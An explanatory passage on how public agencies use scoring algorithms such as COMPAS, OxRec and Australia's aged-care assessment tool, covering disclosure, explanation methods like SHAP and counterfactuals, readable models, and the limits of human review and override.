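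BOSCO contains no learned model. The conditions for the discount were already public, so the dispute was about whether the program followed them. Settling that required reading the code or testing the program thoroughly.

The table applies the five requirements to four of these cases, as things stood before the courts stepped in.

| | Loomis | Houston | Idaho | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Of the cut, but not the reasons | Not automatically |
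| Inputs | 21 answers | In part | In part | No |
| Rule | No | No | No | No |
| Way to show an error | Only through other evidence about him | None for the calculation | Almost none | None for the risk model |
| Someone able to change the result | The judge could disregard the score | No prompt correction | Managers, on narrow grounds | Only when a later decision followed |

Loomis had more than the others, which helps explain why he lost.

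### Testing the arguments for secrecy

For public agencies, the most serious argument against publication is that it would help people cheat. Tax offices can't announce which returns they will audit. Cofone and Strandburg accept this in principle but argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions are met. The score must be a loose enough proxy for the real goal to leave room for cheating. People must be able to change the published feature. The change must be worth the effort and money it takes. And it must improve a person's result without making them more deserving of it.

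Most features fail at least one of these conditions. A defendant who learns how heavily COMPAS weights past arrests cannot undo those arrests. In the invented town, a family that knew all the weights could lower its score only by earning more steadily, claiming less or hiding a grown child. The first two are harmless, and the office could catch the lie about the child by checking the address register.

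One of Cofone and Strandburg's examples shows why better measures are usually harder to game. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. Anyone can complete ten hours of volunteering in a weekend or two, but hardly anyone will volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. Some good measures are still easy to game. Entering a gang's secret meeting place may be excellent evidence of membership, but the gang can meet elsewhere as soon as it learns that the police are watching.

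People assessed by an algorithm can't game the choice of training data, because only the designer controls it. The British welfare department's refusal to describe the data behind its Universal Credit model is therefore hard to justify. A detailed description might reveal which types of fraud the department already knows about, but the department could omit those details and still explain how staff chose the past cases used as training data.

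Trade secrecy protects companies that invest in a product from rivals who would copy it. An agency that builds its own tool has no such rivals, and if it pays a company to develop one, the contract already covers the cost. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a finished commercial product such as COMPAS. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that even then, a market rewards good products only if buyers can judge their quality. Houston bought scores for years without being able to check any of them.

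They say less about privacy, which can be a good reason to withhold records. Checking a Houston teacher's score would require other pupils' test results, and publishing those would be wrong, but a court can let an independent expert examine them in confidence. Privacy doesn't justify hiding weights or cut-offs, which normally don't describe any particular person.

### When to suspect that secrecy hides a poor tool

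Cofone and Strandburg argue more broadly that agencies and companies shouldn't decide alone how much to disclose. They describe a *principal-agent problem*, in which someone (the agent) acts for someone else (the principal) who cannot easily see how well the work is done. Here the agents are the organisations that design, buy and use the tools, and the principal is the public. An agency may put too little effort into accuracy because outsiders won't notice. It may also work hardest on the mistakes it would get blamed for. When a released defendant commits a crime, it makes the news, but hardly anyone hears about a person who was jailed unnecessarily. Automation leaves these incentives in place and makes the important choices harder to see, because it moves them to the people who design or buy the system.

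One proposal is that organisations always publish how often a tool is wrong, in which direction and for which groups. Publishing this would not help anyone cheat or copy the tool. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases could be right for 97% of a group that makes up about 78% of people, and for only 65% of everyone else. If the figures look bad, the organisation would have to explain them. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more, such as the features and their weights, though in sensitive cases only to an oversight body.

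Secrecy is hardest to justify for very poor tools, which contain no valuable invention to protect. Very good tools are usually difficult to game, so they have less need for secrecy, although a commercial developer may have a fair claim to protect its investment. The difficult cases are tools of middling accuracy, probably including those like COMPAS and OxRec, which have AUCs of around 0.7.

However, Cofone and Strandburg put too much weight on differences between groups. They regard a gap like the one in COMPAS's error rates as a strong sign that the designers' interests differed from the public's. But Chouldechova's formula shows that a careful designer could get a similar gap because the groups' base rates differ. Their proposal still works if the gap is only a reason to ask questions. Northpointe could answer by pointing to the different base rates, and the next question would be whether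 arrests measure crime equally well in both groups.

In practice, many agencies don't know their error rates, because they learn the truth only about people they investigate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an agency that can't estimate its errors shouldn't use the tool for important decisions. A modest random sample would usually be enough for a first estimate.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers several of the uses described here. It classes AI systems as high-risk if, for example, public authorities use them to decide on benefits, schools use them to assess pupils, or law-enforcement bodies use them to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the design, build in automatic logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. An authority that uses such a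 system must monitor it and, in most cases, tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system seriously affects them. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right also applies when an official makes the final decision, as is usual in courts and welfare offices. It doesn't include access to the system's weights or source code.

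The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. The current consolidated text gives the date that applies.

The Act also applies only to AI, and people disagree about whether OxRec is AI. The definition requires a system to "infer" its outputs from its inputs, and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. One argument for covering OxRec is that it predicts behaviour using weights its developers derived statistically from thousands of past cases. The argument against is that the probation services' software learns nothing and only applies a fixed formula, which an officer could work out with a calculator. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't settle the question, because they exclude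 some simple statistical methods from the definition.

The first view seems more convincing, since nobody decided that drug misuse should add 0.571 to a person's total. But the dispute shows a weakness in the Act, because the faults in OxRec would have been just as harmful if everyone agreed that it was not AI. BOSCO probably falls outside the definition, and so would a scheme like Robodebt, which only divided a year's income by 26. People harmed by such programs have to rely on data-protection law, freedom of information and ordinary appeals.

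### A public formula that nobody checked

OxRec's developers published its formula, including every weight, yet the probation services' software used the wrong version for about seven years. Publishing the formula was not enough to reveal the error, because the journal article described only how the software should work. Finding the error required the code or a set of test calculations. Civio's lawyers in Spain wanted BOSCO's source code for the same reason.

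Someone also has to do the comparison. A suspect who gets a risk score of 54.7% has no particular reason to doubt the arithmetic, and a defence lawyer with a few hours for the whole case will probably spend them on other things. The experts in Idaho cost more than most individuals could recover by correcting their own budgets. It makes more sense for an inspectorate or auditor to test the software once for everyone, as the Dutch Inspectorate eventually did.

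Still, the services could have made the fault much easier for outsiders to find. Each report could have listed the 13 answers, the formula and the resulting percentage. Anyone with the published article and a calculator could then have seen that a man who had never been in prison had been scored as a prisoner. With so many assessments every year, only one person would have had to check for the fault to be found.

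## What explanations and simpler models can show

OxRec's formula fits on one line, while Rotterdam's welfare model, with its 315 features, would have been much harder to check by hand. An agency can run a second program that explains each of a complex model's results afterwards, or avoid needing one by choosing a model simple enough to read.

### Dividing a score among its features

*Feature attribution* divides a score among the features behind it. A popular method called SHAP does this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each feature gets the average amount by which learning it changes the score, taken over every order in which the features could be learned.

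Suppose a benefits office uses a model with only two features and flags households that score above 30%. Each cell of this table contains a quarter of all households, so the average score is 21%.

| | Did not move last year | Moved last year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady earnings | 10% | 14% |
| Irregular earnings | 20% | 40% |

A family that has irregular earnings and moved last year scores 40%, 19 points above the average of 21%. Someone who learned about the earnings first would raise the estimate by 9 points to 30%, the average for households with irregular earnings. The move would then add the other 10 points. In the opposite order, the move adds 6 points and the earnings add 13.

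| | Earnings | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings first | 9 | 10 |
| Move first | 13 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11 | 8 |

If *v* is the average score when only the features in brackets are known, the calculation for earnings is

$$\phi_{\text{earnings}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{earnings}) - v(\text{nothing})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{move})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-21) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-27) = 11$$

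The family can use these numbers to decide which entries to check first, but not to predict what would happen if the office corrected one. Suppose the move is a clerk's mistake. Correcting it would lower the family's score to 20%, but subtracting the move's 8 points gives 32%, so the family might wrongly conclude that the office would flag it anyway. The Shapley value is smaller than the real change because it compares the family with an average that includes other people who moved, and because it splits the joint effect of the two features between them.

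### The smallest change that would alter the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in someone's data that would have led to a different result. For example, the office might write that it would not have flagged a claimant if her recorded income had been £200 lower. In its strict form, the explanation is the smallest such change:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v} \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{result}(x+v) \neq \text{result}(x)$$

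Here *x* is the person's data, *v* is the change and ‖*v*‖ is its size. Programs usually search by trial and error, so they may miss the smallest change.

An explanation that shows how close someone was to the cut-off is more useful if she suspects a mistake. If her employer reported a £200 payment twice, she knows that correcting it would clear her. If her recorded income is right, she learns that she was close to the cut-off, but not whether the cut-off is sensible.

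Often any of several changes would alter the result. The family in the example would fall below 30% with steady earnings or without the move, and which change is "smaller" depends on how the office measures size. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) describes a rejected borrower who could cut her debts and save more, or find a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender can't know which is easier for her. A benefit claimant, by contrast, needs to find the entry most likely to be wrong, which may not be the one with the smallest change.

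### Different explanations of the same case

Two attributions can differ even if both are correct. Suppose the office compares the family with the households it reviewed last year, of which 80% had irregular earnings and half had moved, and the two were unrelated. The average score in that group is 26.4%, and the same method now attributes 4.4 points to earnings and 9.2 to the move. The move has become the main reason, although the model, the family and its score haven't changed.

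Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. (A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) *XALIGN* (2026) reports that data scientists interviewed in earlier research often met such disagreements at work but lacked a straightforward way to make sense of them.

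Some of the disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many of these methods calculate different things, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. It advises checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same comparison group before blaming either one. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods can disagree just because features are related to each other, for instance if people with irregular earnings move more often. But a claimant normally gets one explanation and doesn't know which comparison group the office chose.

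Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same yes-or-no answers. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between models based on decision trees and linear models, which add up weighted features. For example, earlier convictions might be the main reason for a defendant's high-risk rating in one model, and age in the other.

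Both explanations may still be right, each about its own model. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the comparison group, so two models that gave everyone exactly the same score would also have the same SHAP values. The models in the study had to agree only on the final yes or no, so their scores, and therefore their SHAP values, could differ. Each explanation partly reflects which model the agency happened to pick, but the defendant may take it for a fact about herself.

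### Explanations chosen to look innocent

An organisation with several valid explanations to choose from can pick the least embarrassing one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose loan application fails. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have succeeded if she had been a man.

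They tested whether an auditor could catch such a lender, using a standard dataset on adults' incomes. For each person, a program produced ten possible explanations. The lender claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest features but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten people would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100, eight had a possible explanation that changed fewer features than the one the lender gave.

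An auditor who doesn't know the program's random starting points is even less likely to catch the lender. Hinns and colleagues paired runs that avoided the sensitive features with runs that could use any feature. In 25 of 100 pairs, the runs that avoided them produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so an auditor could not reliably tell from the quality of the explanations that the lender was avoiding those features. Because detection afterwards is unreliable, they recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible.

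An auditor who can run the model would do better to ignore the lender's explanations, change only the sex of each applicant and count how many results change. But this test won't reveal proxies. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, describe a man whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation lists facts that are enough to guarantee this rating, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. It does not mention gender, but none of the single women in their data had asked for a car loan, so the explanation applied only to men.

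Sonna and Grastien call the decision biased, which seems too strong on this evidence alone, since a single woman who did ask for a car loan might get the same rating. Still, the example shows why an agency can't prove that a model is neutral by citing explanations that leave out gender.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also proves that, for models that may be arbitrarily complex, SHAP values and counterfactuals don't narrow down how the model could treat other cases. For example, if the claimant whose recorded income was £200 too high knows nothing else about the model, she can't even conclude that it would have cleared her if her recorded income had been £250 lower. The same explanations become informative if she knows that the model is fairly simple, such as a decision tree with only a few levels.

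### The case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that public bodies making decisions with serious consequences shouldn't use models that need a separate explanation. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, one person in ten gets a false account. This objection is strongest against explanations that use a simpler model to imitate a complex one. Exact SHAP values and counterfactuals are computed from the model itself, though they have the other problems described above.

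She also argues that readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so, if the data consists of meaningful entries such as age or number of arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. She suspects that readable models exist for many problems, because many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on the same data, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

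Finding it can take a lot of computing. A program called CORELS searches for a short list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of past cases classified wrongly} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the share of errors by at least one percentage point. For the Florida defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, the program found this list:

1. Predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20.
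2. Otherwise, predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
3. Otherwise, predict one for people with more than three earlier offences.
4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply them in seconds, and they leave less room for typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

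The comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret score, but a weaker one against complexity. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The simpler rules are harsh, since they predict an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with no record. But anyone can see this, so a court could discuss whether to accept it.

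Rudin proposes banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform. The reporting requirement seems easy to justify, because an agency should want this information anyway.

### Two features against 137

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simple models and untrained people. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, according to the course notes *Dressel and Farid (2018)*. Online workers read short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants, which gave their sex, age and criminal history, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the workers' pooled answers were right in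 67% of cases and COMPAS was right in 65.2%, which is not a significant difference.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression, the type of model used in the invented town, to seven features. It was right in 66.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, which uses 137 features. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* explains that a version with only age and the number of earlier convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. None of these results is impressive, because predicting no new arrest for all 1,000 defendants would have been right in about 52% of cases.

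Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then tried three other datasets, and the statistical tools did better than people in all three. The experiments had 645 participants in total. One reason people did better in the original study is that they were told after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely are. When the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of defendants had, people were right in 83% of cases with this feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS was right in 89%, the same as predicting that nobody would be arrested.

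The share of correct answers is a poor guide when events are rare, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well participants and risk-assessment tools ranked people by risk. In one state where 9% of people returned to prison, participants received 15 facts about each person. The half they rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, little more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an established questionnaire, the LSI-R, and 80% for the researchers' own model.

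Dressel and Farid's finding doesn't show that two features are enough everywhere. One model ranked people better with 15 facts than with five, although its share of correct answers barely changed. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods*, a published reply, reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data and found that statistical models gave better probability estimates than the online workers.

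But the model that made good use of 15 facts was another logistic regression, so this result supports using more information rather than using models that nobody can read. Complex models have an advantage when features interact, as earnings and moving do in the two-feature office. A linear model fitted there by least squares would give scores of 6%, 18%, 24% and 36% instead of 10%, 14%, 20% and 40%. Every score is four points off, but the households stay in the same order, so an office that works down a list would check the same people. With stronger interactions, a linear model can get the order wrong too.

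Complex models seem to predict reoffending only slightly better than simple ones. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that logistic regression performed about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Newer methods may do better, but an agency can find out only by comparing them on its own records. Rudin accepts that complex models have a large advantage with images, so an office that wants to read scanned payslips automatically will probably need one.

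### When staff can see how the model works

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily make staff more likely to follow it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many items to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, the employees got recommendations from a readable formula, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

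Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that employees accepted an opaque model's recommendations more often than a readable formula's. In interviews, they described making up stories about why the formula had gone wrong and then overruling it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". It led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well.

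But the models differed in more than readability. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers think this made them trust it. Accepting more recommendations is an advantage only if the recommendations are good, and it would have been better to question a faulty tool like OxRec a little more. An employee who sends too few handbags to a shop soon finds out, while a probation officer may never learn that a score was wrong.

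### Which mistakes each approach can reveal

The table applies both approaches to failures described in earlier sections.

| Failure | Explanation of one result | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in a file | Often, if it names the entry | Yes, if people also see their own data |
| A year's income spread evenly | Only if it shows the fortnightly figures | Yes |
| Wrong weight or swapped formulas | Rarely | Yes, if someone compares the software with the intended model |
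| Medical cost in place of illness | No | No, but a large weight on past spending is a warning |
| Skewed selection of past cases | No | No |
| Cut-off that flags too many people | Only how close this person was to it | The cut-off, but not how many flags are wrong |

A Black patient given a perfect explanation of her hospital score would have learned that her low past bills had lowered it. But Obermeyer and colleagues needed blood tests and diagnoses from many people to discover that equally ill White patients had higher scores. Likewise, Rotterdam could have published every weight in its model without learning anything about the people it had never investigated.

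Explanations can be more useful to an agency's own staff than to claimants, because staff can compare many of them. Rudin describes a medical neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this.

A counterfactual could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas in the same way. In the earlier example, the software estimated a 54.7% risk for a man outside prison. If the probation services had asked for his risk after a year in prison, with his other answers unchanged, the estimate would have fallen to 43.2%, although Dutch prisoners reoffend much more often than people outside prison. A program that suggests only changes a person could usefully make would never have produced this counterfactual, so someone at the probation services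 would have had to think to ask for it.

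## Why human review misses errors

The probation officer who saw a risk of 54.7% for a man outside prison was free to disregard the figure, but had no particular reason to think it was wrong. Elsewhere staff lack the time to check, which is partly why HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process. Others notice a mistake but have no power to change the result. These problems weaken the defence agencies often give when someone criticises a tool, which is that a person makes the decision and can correct the computer.

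Review can also make results worse. Suppose a tool gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overturns 40 of the 100 wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, which seems a good performance. But 5% of 900 is 45, so there are now 60 + 45 = 105 errors instead of 100. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer overturns and *w* the share of right ones, the error rate after review is

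$$e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,w$$

Review lowers the error rate *e* only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. When it is wrong in 30%, a ratio of 2.4 is enough, and the same reviewer would cut the errors in 1,000 cases from 300 to 215.

### Why reviewers go along with a score

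*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's result even when other information shows that it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, each with a diagnosis suggested by a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although all had been trained in using AI and could ignore the advice.

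In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. Some participants had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark errors, presumably because objecting meant more work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Many agencies require staff to give written reasons for departing from a score but not for following it, which may discourage the corrections the agencies rely on.

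Training can have the same effect. The training podcast for Dutch probation officers compares unaided judgement to a coin toss. An officer who believes this will take any disagreement with OxRec as a sign of their own mistake. The comparison also makes the tool sound better than it is. OxRec's AUC for violent reoffending is 0.68, which means that if one person goes on to reoffend violently and another doesn't, it gives the wrong person the higher risk score about a third of the time.

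Deferring to a score may be reasonable for someone with very little time. A caseworker with 40 files a day has about 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can check about ten files and must accept the score for the other 30.

### Australia's home-care assessments

In Australia, the people reviewing the results had plenty of information and often disagreed with them, but they were not allowed to act on their disagreement. Its home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, this can take three hours for someone with complex needs, and about 24% of assessments are done by telephone.

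The program then puts the person in one of eight funding levels. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing stresses that the program uses no AI, only rules set out in law, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Internal papers that the department released under freedom-of-information law show that the calculation starts with what the person can do, then considers how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of people with similar abilities. A separate algorithm sets their priority, which affects how long they wait for a place.

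The published rules cover the first two steps but leave out the third, which consists of regression equations. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the funding algorithm, because it was "not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. The Ombudsman considered the tool a "technological black box" without more transparency.

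The department built the algorithm on data from about 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed this data, thought it prudent to run such a system alongside ordinary funding decisions for a period before letting it determine them. They did not examine whether the algorithm worked well enough to do without a human decision-maker. They also noted that assessors had used the incontinence and depression questionnaires with under 3% of participants each, or fewer than about 660 people. Few people may have met the criteria for these questionnaires, but the small numbers leave little evidence about how incontinence and depression affect the care people need.

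### An override that staff may not use

In the trials, assessors could override the result. Under guidance from May 2025, they could still accept or adjust it, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. But according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the government had decided to remove this power about a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget. The department issued the manual setting out the new limits on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started.

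The software kept its override function, but the manual restricted it to a few purposes, such as recommending end-of-life care or a move to a care home. Assessors were not allowed to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. They had to enter a reason for each override, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, so the employers have a strong interest in keeping overrides rare.

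A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the legal decision but can't change the level either. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. An official replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the form properly and that it accurately represents the person. Assessors can add notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor writes that a man's wife, who does all the lifting, is about to have an operation, the note can influence his support plan but not the money available for the plan.

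HelloCare (2026) reports that one assessor resigned in protest and that assessors compared the process to "Russian roulette". Lynda Henderson, who represented an advocacy organisation in the group that helped shape the tool, said the group had intended something much more flexible. When wrong results became public, the department blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. This is fair if an assessor enters a wrong answer, but not if the answers are right and the level is still too low, because the assessor has then done everything the department allows.

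### What the requests for review show

An older person can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 such requests from November 2025 to about early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. She calls this a nearly sixfold increase, but the 989 requests were made in only about seven months, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold.

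| Outcome of 606 finished reviews | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal basis for a review | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finished reviews, but in 59% of those that ended with the decision either confirmed or changed. The second figure better describes decisions that got a full review, and it is close to the 62% of reviewed care budgets that staff in Idaho raised. As in Idaho, though, people with bad results are more likely to complain. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if that pace continued, under 1% of people asked for a review. These figures don't show how many of the others have the wrong level. Frail people may not have the energy to object, and a review can take up to 90 days.

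The figures also don't show what the reviewers corrected. The department told its staff that the only ongoing home-care level the rules allow is the one the algorithm produces. If the same rules bind the reviewers, they probably made many of the 132 changes by correcting answers, not because they disagreed with the formula.

### The argument for consistency

The government's main defence is that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that people with similar needs got very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25% of approved packages were at the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in health might explain some of this, but hardly a share more than twice the national one. Assessors' judgement can therefore cause errors too, and the people being assessed are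 unlikely to notice because they don't know what another assessor would have given them.

Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people can also leave money unspent when no nearby provider has staff available.

The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, claimed that a bill to restore the override would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), supporting someone at home costs the government about $30,000 a year. At that rate, $6 billion would support 200,000 people for a year. Yet Rae also said that the tool failed to capture the needs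 of only a "small number of people". This statement and his cost estimate can both be true only if assessors would raise funding for many people whose level is already right. They might, but the government has published no evidence that they would.

Consistency also saves less than it appears to if some people get too little help and have to move into a care home. A care home place costs the government about $123,000 a year, and the government pays an extra $93,000 a year for each person who moves early. The Inspector-General, who monitors the system for the government, therefore recommended restoring the override by the end of 2026.

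### Corrections, escalation and the inquiries

In June 2026 the government let assessors correct mistakes in a finished assessment. If the corrected answers produce a different level, a more senior official chooses between the two results, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). This helps people whose assessor ticked the wrong box, because their only remedy before was a formal review.

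Assessors who can't override the algorithm may also be tempted to change the answers it uses. An assessor who thinks a woman needs level 5 when the algorithm gives her level 4 may look for an answer to "correct", for example by changing "needs some help with washing" to "needs full help". She gets the right funding, but her record is now false. If enough assessors do this, the department will see few disagreements and will later adjust the algorithm using answers that assessors changed to fit their own judgement. Letting assessors override the result openly and give a reason would at least show where the formula fails.

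In mid-2026 the Senate passed the opposition's bill, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors change results they judge to be wrong, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to a new assessment. It still has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised a narrower route, in which a delegate could refer a case to the head of the department, who could decide differently. If delegates referred just 1% of assessments, the head would receive about 2,000 cases a year, or eight every working day.

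EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. Its trials had used earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its own route for complex cases, due to open in January 2027.

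A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in late November and recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) rightly adds that an override does not repair the software that produced the wrong result. If the formula gives too little weight to dementia, each assessor has to notice the error separately, and some will miss it.

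None of these inquiries has established how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test the clinical results, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no study has measured how well those results predict the services people later need. The value of an override depends heavily on the tool's error rate, according to the formula at the start of this section. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

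### The hotline staff who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, staff on its child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call about possible abuse or neglect. The first version of the scoring tool used county records to predict whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated, and whether somebody would call about the child again if it didn't. Both outcomes are proxies for harm to the child. If the predicted chance of removal was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

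After the launch, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the inputs, so staff sometimes unknowingly saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

The scores did influence staff decisions, which matched them more closely after the launch than before. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. For example, among calls displayed with the same low score, they investigated more often when the correct score would have been higher.

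They could do this because they had heard or read the allegation, which was not part of the score, and could look up much of the family's history in the county's records. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. It is harder for a probation officer who is told that their judgement is a coin toss, or for a British official who receives a list of supposed emigrants and whose only evidence is the missing flight.

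The study treats the recalculated score as the right answer. It therefore shows that staff noticed faulty inputs, but it doesn't show that they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a poor guide to a child's safety.

### When judges overrule a score

Judges also have information that an algorithm lacks, but in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of these judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. This fits the finding from New York that judges would have done better by following their own usual practice more consistently.

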